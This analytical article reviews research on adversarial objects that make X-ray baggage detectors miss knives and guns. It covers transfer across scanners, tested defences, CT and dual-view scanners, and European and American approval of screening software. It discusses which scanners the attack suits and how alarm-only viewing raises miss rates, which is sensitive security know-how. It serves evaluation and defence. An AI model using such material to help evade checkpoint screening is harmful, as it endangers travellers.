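Detectors also have to transfer to a new scanner when an operator buys one. Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this at Durham University with images from two manufacturers' scanners. One set showed cabin baggage that the researchers had packed and scanned on a Smiths Detection machine. The other was part of SIXray, the subway collection, which comes from a Nuctech machine. The researchers trained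 three detectors on each set and tested them on both. The scores below are mAP for firearms and knives, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test images | Detector | Trained on the same scanner | Trained on the other scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuctech | Faster R-CNN | 86 | 85 |
| Nuctech | Mask R-CNN | 84 | 81 |
| Nuctech | RetinaNet | 86 | 83 |
| Smiths | Faster R-CNN | 88 | 91 |
| Smiths | Mask R-CNN | 85 | 79 |
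| Smiths | RetinaNet | 81 | 76 |

Most of the detectors lost only 1 to 6 points when the scanner changed. Faster R-CNN even did better on the Smiths images when it had trained on the Nuctech ones. Gaus and colleagues conclude that the Nuctech images are the better training set overall, but the other two detectors had the opposite result. The two sets also differ in their bags and knives, as well as in the scanner used.

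Newer results are less encouraging. Cani and colleagues used EDS, a 2022 dataset of images showing ten kinds of everyday item, taken on three scanners that differ in specification and wear. They trained each detector on images from one scanner and tested it on images from another, for all six combinations. The ten detectors' average scores ranged from 41.6 to 65.3, and each detector scored lower on EDS than on any of the other five datasets.

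Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025), in *ALDI-ray*, also used EDS and tried to adapt a detector to the new scanner with unlabelled images from it. A "teacher" copy of the detector makes predictions on mildly altered images, and a "student" copy learns to reproduce them on heavily altered versions. They report an average mAP of 40.2 for an unadapted Faster R-CNN, 56.4 for the adapted detector with the same backbone, and 72.5 for the adapted detector with a transformer backbone. The size of the gain from adaptation is uncertain because it is 16 points when calculated from the scores for scanner pairs but 12 from the scores for individual classes, and the unadapted scores come from an earlier paper.

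Neither study gives scores for training and testing on the same EDS scanner, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from changing scanners. Some of it may come from image scale. Cani and colleagues counted 27% of the items from one scanner as small or medium-sized in the image, compared with 71% from another. The unadapted detector scored lowest, 30.9, when trained on the scanner with mostly large items and tested on the one with mostly smaller items. The kind of item matters too. That detector had an AP of 87 for laptops but 17 for knives, whereas all of Gaus and colleagues' detectors scored at least 66 for knives after changing scanners.

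*OneFocus* (2026) compares its model with a baseline, Velayudhan and colleagues' X-ray assistant STING-BEE, at locating items in the STCray dataset. STING-BEE scored 46.5 when trained on STCray and 38.8 when trained on a different collection. The OneFocus model scored 43.1 without training on STCray. The paper attributes this result partly to better generalisation across scanners, but the datasets differ in their bags and items as well as their scanners.

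### Shared features help both sides

If a gun's outline looks much the same on two scanners, an operator can reuse a detector and needs fewer labelled images from the new machine. This similarity can also help an attacker, because a surrogate trained on public images may resemble the checkpoint's detector even though their training images came from different scanners.

An attack may not transfer between two scanners even when detection is good on both. Suppose one detector recognises a gun mainly by its outline and another mainly by the colour of metal. Both could find most guns on either scanner, but an object that interfered with the outline would mislead only the detector that relied on it. In the earlier formula, the angle θ between two detectors' gradients can be large even when they agree on ordinary images.

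Poor transfer between scanners makes the attacker's surrogate detector less reliable, but it is not a defence, because a detector that performs badly on a new machine makes more mistakes even without an attack. To measure directly how well attacks transfer, researchers would have to design objects using a detector trained on one manufacturer's images, scan them on another manufacturer's machine, and test them against a detector trained for that machine. Gaus and colleagues tested detection across scanners only without attacks, and Liu and colleagues' physical test used detectors trained on images from the same scanner model.

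### Harmless objects that resemble weapons

A detector that relies on outlines may also flag harmless objects whose outlines resemble a threat's. Gaus and colleagues tested this with plain metal brackets, which can look like a firearm in an X-ray image from some angles. They call the brackets adversarial, but they did not optimise them against any detector, and the expected error was a false alarm rather than a miss.

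The test set has 200 images of bags with a bracket and 200 of bags with a real threat, all among ordinary belongings. Any detection in a bag with a real threat counted as a true positive, even under the wrong label, and any detection in a bag with a bracket counted as a false positive. Gaus and colleagues tested twelve combinations of detector, backbone and training set, including these four:

| Detector and backbone | Training images | True positives | False positives |
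|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Smiths | 85.5% | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Smiths | 81.0% | 11.5% |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Nuctech | 60.0% | 7.0% |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | Nuctech | 40.5% | 5.0% |

Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 had the best balance, finding 162 of the 200 threats with 23 false alarms. The paper's abstract highlights the lowest false-positive rate, 5%, but the RetinaNet model that achieved it missed 119 of the 200 threats.

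With 200 images, a rate of 11.5% has a standard error of √(0.115 × 0.885 / 200), or about 2.3 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The confidence threshold used for these rates is also unclear. Gaus and colleagues mention a threshold of 0.7 for the overlap between predicted and true boxes, but a harmless bag has no true box to compare with.

A more serious problem is that the test images came from a third scanner, made by Gilardoni. On bags from the scanner it had trained on, the best-balanced model had 99.9% true positives and no false positives. Gaus and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the brackets, but true positives fell to 81% even on bags with a real threat and no bracket. The change of scanner, or some other difference between the datasets, must have caused that drop.

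The same change could have raised or lowered the false-positive rate. The detector might have mistaken ordinary clutter for weapons because the clutter looked unfamiliar on the new scanner, in which case some of the 23 alarms had nothing to do with the brackets. Or the detector might have become less sensitive to all metal objects, and would have flagged more brackets on a familiar scanner. A third set of images, showing harmless bags without brackets on the Gilardoni scanner, would have helped to separate these effects.

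It is also unclear whether an optimised object would cause more false alarms than a plain bracket, because Liu and colleagues did not test X-Adv on harmless bags.

### What false alarms cost a checkpoint

A false alarm does not help someone hide a weapon, because it leads staff to open the bag. False alarms burden the operator and other travellers, and this burden rises steeply once the staff who search bags are busy.

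Suppose a lane scans 150 bags an hour and one member of staff does all the searches, which take three minutes each on average. If a fraction a of the bags triggers an alarm, that person spends a fraction ρ = 150 × a × 3 / 60 = 7.5a of their time searching. In a standard queueing model, where bags arrive at random and search times vary widely, a bag waits an average of 3ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes before its search begins.

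| Bags that trigger an alarm | Searcher's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 0.5 minutes |
| 5% | 38% | 1.8 minutes |
| 11.5% | 86% | 19 minutes |

Above about 13%, alarms arrive faster than one person can clear them, so the queue keeps growing. The lane's figures are invented, but the same steep rise occurs wherever search capacity is limited.

Gaus and colleagues' rate of 11.5% applies to bags that all contain a bracket, which would be very unusual at a checkpoint. If one bag in ten contained such an object and the lane's other alarms stayed at 2%, the total alarm rate would be 3.15% and the average wait just under a minute. A lane can therefore handle occasional look-alikes. Deliberately disrupting it would require many of them in a short time, or objects that set off the detector far more reliably than a bracket.

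Raising the confidence threshold would shorten the queue but would also miss more threats, and Gaus and colleagues' results suggest that the added misses can far outnumber the false alarms avoided. Their model with the lowest false-positive rate raised 13 fewer false alarms than the best-balanced model but missed 81 more real threats. Because these are two different models rather than one model at two thresholds, a well-tuned detector might offer a better trade-off.

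## Defences and how far they have been tested

Changing the detector's confidence threshold only trades misses against false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested three defences against X-Adv: training the detector with random patches, training it on attacked images, and adding a classifier that looks for signs of an attack. In simulation, the two kinds of training recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost to the attack. They recovered somewhat less with printed objects. It is doubtful how well these gains would hold up against an attacker who knew about the defence. Scanners with a second view or CT should also make an attack harder, but so far the only evidence for this is geometric.

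### Training with random patches

Data augmentation alters training images in ways that should not change their labels. Liu and colleagues added one to four patches in typical X-ray colours to each training image, and trained on equal numbers of altered and unaltered images. This gave the detector many chances to learn to recognise a knife beside an unfamiliar shape. The patches are random and need no optimisation, so this defence takes little computation.

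On OPIXray, the defence raised mAP under attack from 23.05 to 46.69. On images without adversarial objects, mAP hardly changed, falling from 74.06 to 73.94. Liu and colleagues do not name the detector, but its undefended scores match DOAM's. Plain objects had lowered DOAM's mAP by only about 6 points, so better tolerance of clutter cannot explain all of the 24-point gain.

AP under attack rose from 9 to 46 for multi-tool knives but only from 4 to 17 for straight knives, which were the hardest class to detect even without an attack.

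### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training replaces the random patches with examples designed to mislead the detector. In its general form, it looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (I, y) of [ max over a of L(f_θ(I, a), y) ].

- I is a training image and y its correct labels.
- a stands for the adversarial objects added to the image.
- f_θ is the detector with weights θ, and L measures its error.

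In adversarial training, the inner step designs the objects that most mislead the current detector, and the outer step adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the resulting error. Ideally the two steps alternate, because objects designed against earlier weights may no longer be the worst case. This is slow with X-Adv. Liu and colleagues needed about 68 seconds to design objects for ten images, so one pass through OPIXray's 7,109 training images would take more than 13 hours on their hardware. They trained their ordinary detectors for up to 100 passes. They say the test objects differed from those used in training, but not how often they redesigned the objects during adversarial training.

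*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) introduced a defence called RobustDet. The paper reports that earlier adversarial training made detectors only slightly more robust and significantly reduced their accuracy on clean images. RobustDet is designed to avoid this trade-off by estimating whether an image is clean or attacked and adapting its filters accordingly. It also learns to reconstruct a clean version of an attacked image.

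This experiment used an SSD detector, so its result needs a different baseline from the one for random patches:

| Detector | Training | mAP without attack | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | Ordinary | 74.06 | 23.05 |
| DOAM | Random patches | 73.94 | 46.69 |
| SSD | Ordinary | 72.23 | 19.20 |
| SSD | RobustDet with X-Adv objects | 73.49 | 53.47 |

Adversarial training produced a gain of 34 points, compared with 24 for random patches. Liu and colleagues did not test RobustDet with random patches or DOAM with X-Adv objects, so some of the difference may come from RobustDet's architecture.

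Even the better defence left a gap of 20 points between clean and attacked images. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap for RobustDet in general, 20 points at best, so the problem is not limited to X-rays. It also reports that RobustDet outperforms two earlier methods on both clean and attacked images. The starting point for training may be one reason for the remaining gap. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) notes that earlier methods usually started with a backbone trained on clean images and introduced attacked images only in the final stage, on the smaller detection dataset.

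The defence depends heavily on the kind of attacked example used in training. Liu and colleagues also trained RobustDet on projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard digital attack that makes small changes to pixels across the whole image. Under X-Adv, the resulting detector had an AP of 20 for folding knives and 5 for multi-tool knives, compared with 24 and 13 for the undefended SSD, so training on pixel noise gave no protection for those two classes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise making slight changes everywhere, whereas an object makes a large change in one place.

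### The defences on real scans

Liu and colleagues repeated the two more successful defences with printed objects in real bags:

| Training | mAP without attack | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (DOAM) | 91.35 | 33.16 |
| Random patches | 90.57 | 51.16 |
| Adversarial training with X-Adv objects | 91.12 | 59.15 |

Both defences worked outside the simulation, but the printed objects still lowered the defended detectors' scores by 39 and 32 points. Small shifts and rotations of the objects had raised the undefended DOAM's score to 50.97, so random patches protected the detector about as much as slight movement in the bag did. The adversarially trained detector's gain of 26 points is approximate because that detector was probably again based on SSD, for which there is no undefended physical result.

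Adversarial training did less well on utility knives. Their AP under attack was 17.54, compared with 37.42 after training with random patches. Without an attack it was 70.59, about 13 points below the undefended DOAM's. Some of this could be chance, since the test had perhaps 20 knives of each kind. But the result is still a reason not to choose a defence by mAP alone, especially as mAP without an attack does not show the loss.

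### A classifier that looks for attacks

The third defence leaves the detector alone. A second network examines each image and estimates whether it contains adversarial objects, so that staff can search the bag whatever the detector reports. Liu and colleagues trained such a classifier on images attacked with meshAdv, an older method that also shapes three-dimensional objects but lacks X-Adv's scanner formula and search for positions. They then tested it on X-Adv images. Accuracy was poor, but another measure, the AUC, was very high:

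| Dataset | Detector attacked in training | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPIXray | DOAM | 62.66% | 97.99 |
| OPIXray | LIM | 56.66% | 96.53 |
| HiXray | DOAM | 76.73% | 97.95 |
| HiXray | LIM | 74.72% | 98.91 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the classifier fails to generalise from one attack to the other, and they say in their conference slides that such classifiers cannot reach high accuracy. However, the AUC figures suggest a different explanation.

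AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of attacked images the classifier flags against the share of clean images it flags, as the threshold moves from strict to loose. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on one particular threshold.

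Suppose a classifier gives four clean images scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and four attacked ones scores of 0.18, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45. The attacked image scores higher in 15 of the 16 clean-attacked pairs, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 94%. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels every image clean and its accuracy is 50%. With the same scores and a threshold of 0.25, it labels seven of the eight images correctly.

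It is possible to work out how much accuracy a better threshold must allow. Let J be the largest difference, at any threshold, between the share of attacked images flagged and the share of clean images flagged. The ROC curve can then never rise more than J above the diagonal, which limits the area under it (now on a scale of 0 to 1):

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)²/2, and therefore J ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

For the lowest AUC in the table, 0.9653, J is at least 0.74. If half of the images are attacked, the best possible accuracy is (1 + J)/2, or at least 87%. With a different mix, some threshold would still have given at least 74%. The classifier's actual accuracy was 57%. It evidently ranked the images well but used a poor threshold, perhaps because X-Adv images scored higher than clean ones but lower than the meshAdv images it was trained on. Liu and colleagues are right that something did not transfer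 between the attacks, but the problem seems to have been the threshold more than the ability to tell the images apart.

An operator could set the threshold without having seen the new attack, for instance at the score that only 1% of clean images exceed. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 98 would catch about 72% of attacked images. That rate is useful but not enough to rely on alone, and false alarms on 1% of harmless bags would add to staff's existing searches.

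I would be more cautious about what the classifier had learned.

This test used simulated attack images, and Liu and colleagues report no test on printed objects, so the classifier may partly have recognised traces of the simulation. They also don't report how it scored bags with plain objects, and a classifier that flagged any small dense item would be of little use in ordinary luggage.

*X-Detect* (2023) is an example of a fuller test. The system is designed to detect adversarial patches in camera images from a smart shopping cart. Its developers tested it in both digital and physical scenes and reported no false alarms in the four attack scenarios they examined. They also tested it against attacks that took the defence into account.

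### Attackers who know the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after a defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works. A 2020 survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, calls evaluations without adaptive attackers "of very limited utility".

A defence can succeed against one attack for reasons that do not extend to others. A detector trained on X-Adv objects learns from one family of shapes, all made from the same starting shape by the same procedure. If the test objects also come from that family, a high score may mean only that the detector has learned to recognise the family. Liu and colleagues used new objects made by the same procedure, which rules out plain memorisation but not this possibility.

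Averages can also hide a weakness. Suppose attack A makes a detector miss the knives in bags 1 and 2, and attack B makes it miss those in bags 3 and 4. The detector finds half of the knives under either attack alone, but none if the attacker can choose the better attack for each bag. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends taking the worst result across attacks for each image, then averaging over the images.

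Liu and colleagues do not say whether they redesigned their test objects against the defended detectors. If they reused objects designed for the undefended ones, part of the improvement could be because attacks normally weaken when transferred to a different detector. Undefended DOAM scored between 39 and 55 against objects designed on the other three detectors, and its score of 46.69 with the random-patch defence lies within that range. The evidence for adversarial training is stronger, because SSD scored 53 with it, while undefended SSD scored no more than 46 against transferred objects. The physical tests also suggest that both defences had a real effect. In those tests, objects designed on DOAM worked at least as well against LIM and Faster R-CNN as against DOAM itself, so merely using a different detector did not help.

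Defences in other fields have a poor record. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, even though the original papers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks must be carefully tuned to each defence and cannot be automated.

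Some defences hold up better. *PBCAT* (2025) presents an adversarial training method for camera-based detectors and tests it in strong adaptive settings. A Faster R-CNN trained this way kept an AP of 60.2 and 56.4 for people under two attacks that use adversarial textures. These figures are not comparable with those for luggage, but they suggest that adversarial training can withstand a serious attempt to break it.

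An attacker does not know how a manufacturer trained its detector, which makes an adaptive attack less likely, and the existing results give some evidence about a person who simply reuses the published attack. Adaptive tests are still relevant because Liu and colleagues publicly recommend particular defences. An attacker could guess that a manufacturer has adopted one and prepare a surrogate accordingly. Liu and colleagues also suggest combining adversarial training with the attack classifier. If each failed independently in 30% of cases, both would fail in only 9%, but an adaptive attacker would look for objects that defeat both together, so 9% would be too low an estimate.

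### What a second view adds

Many newer scanners record the bag from above and from the side, so items that overlap or lie close together in one image can be well separated in the other. For example, two items at the same point along the belt, but 3 cm apart across it and 15 cm apart in height, are 3 cm apart in the top view and 15 cm apart in the side view.

The adversarial object is also the same solid in both images, so an attacker cannot design the two appearances separately. With parallel beams, both views must show the same extent along y, the axis they share. For an object of one material, both must also show the same total attenuation at each value of y, because they add up the same slice of matter in different directions. A second view therefore makes the attack harder but not impossible, since the two appearances can still differ a good deal within these limits. For example, a cylinder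 as tall as it is wide looks like a disc from one end and a square from the side.

How much a second view hinders an attempt to hide a weapon depends on how the software combines the views. Suppose the software raises an alarm if it detects a knife in either view, and an attack hides the knife in 70% of the images from each direction. If the two outcomes are independent, the knife escapes detection in both views 49% of the time. If the attack always succeeds or fails in both views together, the figure stays at 70%. The second view also helps less when a flat blade lies edge-on to it and appears as a thin line. The same rule makes false alarms easier to cause, because misleading one view is enough.

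Hong and colleagues used a version of this rule as the baseline for DAGNet. For each class, it takes the higher of the two views' scores. DAGNet instead lets the network exchange information between the views before it reaches a decision. They compared the two on DvXray, a dataset of 16,000 image pairs with 15 classes of prohibited item, of which 11,000 pairs show no prohibited item:

| Backbone | Higher score of the two views | DAGNet |
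|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.5 | 85.3 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| RegNet | 81.0 | 85.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.5 | 91.0 |

These mAP scores are for naming the items in a bag without drawing boxes around them, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier scores. Both columns use two views, so the gain of 2.5 to 4.8 points comes from a better way of combining them and does not measure the benefit of adding a second view. None of the bags contained adversarial objects.

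The more accurate method may not be the more robust one. When the views stay separate until the end, a disturbance in the top view cannot affect the score from the side view. Once the network mixes them, it might use the side view to correct the top view, or the disturbance might spread to the side view. Only an attack on both versions would show which is more robust.

According to *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025), human screeners compare the top and side images to mentally reconstruct objects, whereas existing dual-view models mostly treat the second image as extra input without modelling the geometry that connects the two. A model that used this geometry could check whether its detections in the two views are compatible, which might give an attacker one more condition to satisfy.

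### Computed tomography

Two views still leave some arrangements ambiguous. Take a slice of a bag divided into four cells, where 1 means metal and 0 means air:

| Slice A | | Slice B | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row and column adds up to 1 in both slices, so beams from the top and side cannot distinguish them. A diagonal beam from top left to bottom right can, because it crosses two cells of metal in slice A and none in slice B. CT measures from many directions and uses the results to calculate the attenuation in every small cell, or voxel, of the bag.

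In a CT volume, a book no longer darkens a blade beneath it. Wang, Ismail and Breckon (2019) make this point in *An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images*, and add that even several ordinary X-ray views still suffer from overlap and changes of orientation. Their system divides the volume into separate objects and classifies each by its material. In tests of ordinary detection, without adversarial attacks, it detected around 90% of the threat materials, with a false-alarm probability below 20%.

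CT would remove the part of X-Adv's effect that comes from partly covering the prohibited item. The rest might remain, because a network that examines a volume also responds to an item's surroundings. The attacks on LiDAR show that detectors can make mistakes on three-dimensional data too. An object designed for a flat image would probably lose much of its effect in a CT scanner, because it would appear as a complete solid, which the attacker had never optimised. The effect of an object designed for CT from the start is harder to predict.

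As of October 2026, there is no known published attack on a dual-view or CT baggage detector, and no known test of X-Adv's printed objects in such a scanner. The lack of successful attacks is weak evidence that these detectors are resistant, because it may only mean that nobody has tried.

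## What the findings mean for screening in service

Liu and colleagues attacked research detectors that analyse flat X-ray images. The detectors now approved for European airports work with CT scanners, for which there is no known published attack, so the results do not carry over directly. But some airports use the software to choose which images a person looks at, which makes any weakness in it more serious.

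### Frankfurt and Maastricht

Frankfurt Airport uses an automatic prohibited item detection system (APIDS) at its security checkpoints. According to *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, published by the airport's operator, Fraport, the software works with more than 50 CT scanners across all the terminals. Passenger Terminal Today dates the announcement to 22 January 2026. The German Interior Ministry set the certification requirements, and Fraport and the Federal Police tested the system together for several months. The equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz has put the number of security lanes at roughly 160. If that figure still holds, the software covers only part of the airport.

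Staff make the final decision on flagged items, but Fraport does not say whether they also look at images of bags the software does not flag. Smiths Detection, which makes the scanners, called the German certification of its own detector a step towards "alarm only viewing", which suggests that staff at German checkpoints still viewed every image at that point.

Maastricht Aachen Airport started using a Smiths Detection system for hold baggage on 1 July 2026, Passenger Terminal Today reported. The dual-energy CT scanner can process more than 1,800 bags an hour, or one every two seconds. One person could not study every image at that speed, so the software has to clear most of the bags or a team has to share the work. The companies claim greater accuracy and fewer false alarms, but the report gives no figures for either.

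Liu and colleagues' results have little bearing on Maastricht. Passengers may generally pack knives and scissors in hold baggage, where screening concentrates on explosives. Explosives have no characteristic outline, so a detector has to recognise them mainly by their material.

The results are more relevant to Frankfurt, where the software does look for prohibited items in carry-on bags. But that software works with CT volumes instead of flat images, and outsiders cannot tell how closely a commercial detector resembles the older research designs that Liu and colleagues attacked.

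The attack is better suited to the flat-image scanners that still make up most of the equipment in service, including those at railway stations.

### Which images a person must see

European rules treat flat X-ray machines and CT scanners differently. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a screener to view every image of cabin baggage from ordinary X-ray equipment. Prohibited-item software may analyse the image instead of a screener only when the scanner is an explosive detection system (EDS), which raises an alarm for explosives automatically. This is narrower than the 2016 wording, which let "auto clear software" analyse images in a screener's place.

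Staff must resolve every alarm that the software raises, but the regulation does not require anyone to look at a bag that triggers no alarm. Smiths Detection promotes this alarm-only viewing as a main selling point of its system. SeeTrue, which makes detection software for other companies' scanners, announced in January 2026 that some airports already used its certified algorithm in an "Image on Alarm Only" mode and had seen immediate gains in throughput. Both companies are describing their own products, and gains in throughput do not show how many items screening misses.

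An EDS provides some protection against plain concealment because it must raise an alarm when it detects an item that prevents it from detecting explosives. Staff must then screen the bag again by another method. A large block of metal could trigger this alarm even if the prohibited-item software reported nothing.

### How the division of labour affects misses

As an invented example, suppose that a screener misses 20% of prohibited items and that an attack raises the software's miss rate from 10% to 60%. The share of items missed overall would then depend heavily on how the screener and the software are combined.

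If the screener and the software both search every bag, and either can stop it, an item gets through only when both miss it. With s for the software's miss rate and h for the screener's, and if their errors are independent, the combined miss rate is

s · h.

This gives 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% without the attack and 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% with it.

If staff see only flagged bags, an item gets through when the software misses it, or when the software flags it and the screener wrongly clears it:

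s + (1 − s) · h.

The miss rate is now 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28% without the attack and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 68% with it. The same attack adds 10 percentage points to the miss rate in the first arrangement and 40 in the second.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to alarm-only viewing, because it assumes that screeners can overrule a software alarm there but that an alarm is enough to stop a bag in the other arrangement. If staff searched every flagged bag and always found the item, the alarm-only figures would be 10% without the attack and 60% with it, an increase of 50 points. Better work on flagged bags therefore reduces total misses, but it doesn't help find the knives that the software misses.

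Alarm-only viewing might also make screeners better at finding prohibited items. People tend to overlook things they rarely encounter, and almost every bag at a checkpoint is harmless. Flagged bags contain prohibited items much more often, so a screener who sees only those has more reason to expect one. The software's mark also shows where to look. Under ordinary conditions this could make up for some of the lost second search, but a successful attack keeps the software from flagging the bag, so the screener never sees it.

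An operator could send a random sample of unflagged bags to a screener. With a 10% sample, the miss rate under attack in the example would fall only from 68% to about 63%, because the screener would not see nine out of ten of the items the software missed. Sampling is more useful for estimating how often the software misses something, but an attack in one bag out of a million would probably not appear in the sample.

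### Whether human and software errors are independent

The figures of 2% and 12% depend on independence, and the same conditions can make an item hard to find for both a person and a program. A thin blade that lies edge-on to the beam is an obvious case. Suppose that 20% of bags with a prohibited item are hard to screen and the rest are easy, with these miss rates:

| Bags | Share | Screener misses | Software misses, no attack | Software misses, attack |
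|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 10% | 2% | 52% |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 42% | 92% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 10% | 60% |

The overall rates are the same as before, but most of the errors now fall on the same bags. As a result, both miss the same 5.2% of items without an attack, more than twice the 2% expected if their errors were independent. Under attack, that share rises to 15.2%. The increase is still 10 percentage points because the attack in this example affects easy and hard bags equally.

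An adversarial object might cause the software to make errors that a person is less likely to share. X-Adv is meant to leave the prohibited item visible, so the software can miss a knife that a screener would easily recognise. This is the main reason to expect a human check to help more against such an attack than against ordinary concealment. The argument is weaker where the object partly covers the item, as X-Adv's implementation allows at the edges.

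Human review offers less protection if the screener is inattentive. Screeners who work with usually reliable software may pay less attention to bags it does not flag, a tendency known as automation complacency. If this raised the screener's miss rate to 40% for unflagged bags, the combined miss rate would be 4% without the attack and 24% with it. The attack would then add 20 percentage points instead of 10, even though staff still viewed every image.

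The important measure for screening in service is the share of the software's misses that a screener also misses, which can't be calculated from their separate scores. Researchers could measure it by showing screeners the same bags with and without adversarial objects, and with and without the software's marks. XAD, Liu and colleagues' dataset of real scans, would suit this test because it shows each test layout with zero to four adversarial objects. Liu and colleagues tested only detectors, so their results do not show how often a person would have caught the knives that the detectors missed.

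### What European approval covers

New software for detecting prohibited items must have an EU Stamp, or at least a pending one, before an EU airport can install it. Since January 2020, the European Commission has required laboratory tests coordinated by the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, before approval. According to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*, test centres in several countries use a common method and compare the results with ECAC and EU performance standards.

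ECAC states that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, although manufacturers and the trade press call a pass "ECAC certification". Each country's aviation security authority decides on approval or certification. In the Netherlands, for example, the national security coordinator approved Smiths Detection's algorithm after the research organisation TNO tested it, according to Passenger Terminal Today.

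ECAC's APIDS list, updated on 28 July (ECAC, 2026), contains products from two developers. SeeTrue's software passed with CT scanners from Analogic and Rapiscan, and Smiths Detection's software passed with the company's own CT scanners. Both meet Standard 1, one of three that the EU provides for. The list shows which products passed but not their detection or false-alarm rates.

The ECAC list identifies each tested configuration closely, down to the version of the algorithm and the trays, and ECAC treats a result as valid only for that configuration. This prevents a manufacturer from testing one product and selling another, but it may also delay the introduction of defences. A detector retrained on attacked images is a new version of the algorithm. ECAC can endorse a change that does not affect detection, as it did for Smiths Detection in May 2026, but a defence is meant to change detection.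 The manufacturer would therefore presumably need new laboratory tests before airports could use the retrained detector.

The same issue arises at Maastricht, where the added detection layer can keep learning about new materials and concealment methods. This could help developers respond to a new attack, but each update could also change performance on items that the earlier version found reliably, and an evaluation of that version would not reveal the change.

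The published EU regulation requires prohibited-item software to detect such items and raise an alarm, but it specifies little about what the software must withstand. A separate decision, C(2015) 8005, sets the detailed requirements, which may go further. The regulation requires an EDS to detect explosives regardless of their shape, position or orientation, but has no equivalent rule for prohibited-item software. Requiring that software to detect items regardless of shape would make little sense, because shape is much of what makes an object a knife. A rule covering only position and orientation would be reasonable, but it would not address X-Adv, which changes what lies near the knife rather than the knife itself.

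### Average performance and the worst case

Even a rigorous approval test may not measure resistance to an attack. Such tests typically estimate how a system performs on a chosen set of bags, while an attacker looks for the bag on which the system does worst.

Suppose that a test set contains three kinds of bag, each with a prohibited item:

| Kind of bag | Share of test set | Software misses |
|---|---|---|
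| Tidy | 80% | 4% |
| Crowded | 19% | 30% |
| One unusual arrangement | 1% | 100% |

The average miss rate is 0.80 × 4 + 0.19 × 30 + 0.01 × 100 = 9.9%. If the laboratory left out the unusual arrangement, the average would fall only to 9.0%, even though an attacker who knew about that arrangement would succeed every time.

If bags of type i make up a share pᵢ of the test set and have a miss rate mᵢ, an ordinary test measures the sum of pᵢ · mᵢ, while an attacker wants the largest mᵢ they can produce. An arrangement that does not appear in the test has a share of zero, so it does not affect the score.

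Testing more bags of the same kinds gives a much more precise average miss rate for those kinds, but no better information about kinds the test set does not include. With 300 bags and a miss rate of 10%, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300), or 1.7 percentage points. With 30,000 bags, it falls to 0.17 percentage points.

The average miss rate also influences what developers improve. In the example, halving the misses in tidy bags lowers the average by 1.6 points, while eliminating the weakness in the unusual arrangement lowers it by 1 point. A manufacturer that had to meet a required average would therefore gain more by working on tidy bags. This is the right priority for ordinary travellers who forget they are carrying a pocket knife, since most of their bags resemble the common types.

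An adversarial test would add a search for failures, in which the tester designs objects against the particular detector, scans them in real bags and reports the worst results as well as the average. It would need plain objects as a control, for the same reasons as the research experiments. Because the outcome would depend on the tester's skill and time, the test could not give the same kind of guarantee as a fixed standard.

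In practice, comparing products fairly also conflicts with attacking them realistically. Laboratories use a common method so that a pass means the same in every country, whereas a realistic attack is tailored to each product. An authority could keep a shared test for ordinary performance and also give an expert team a fixed number of days to attack each system, without expecting the two scores to be comparable.

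### American approval and checks after installation

The European and American systems have moved closer together. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) joined ECAC's evaluation process as an associated authority on 9 June 2025. In July 2026 SeeTrue announced that its software had met the TSA's certification standard, in addition to its European result. The company had first installed the software at Indianapolis International Airport, in lanes for travellers the TSA has vetted in advance. Airports in host cities for the football World Cup received it shortly before the tournament.

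US authorities are also supporting the development of detection software. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned a set of 250 synthetic X-ray images that resemble scans from the TSA's machines, according to FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*. Developers can request the set to build and test their algorithms. The department says it wants fewer false alarms and greater accuracy, which are again measures of ordinary performance. Synthetic images could also make it cheaper to test attacks, but the experiments with printed objects show why simulated results would need confirmation on a real scanner.

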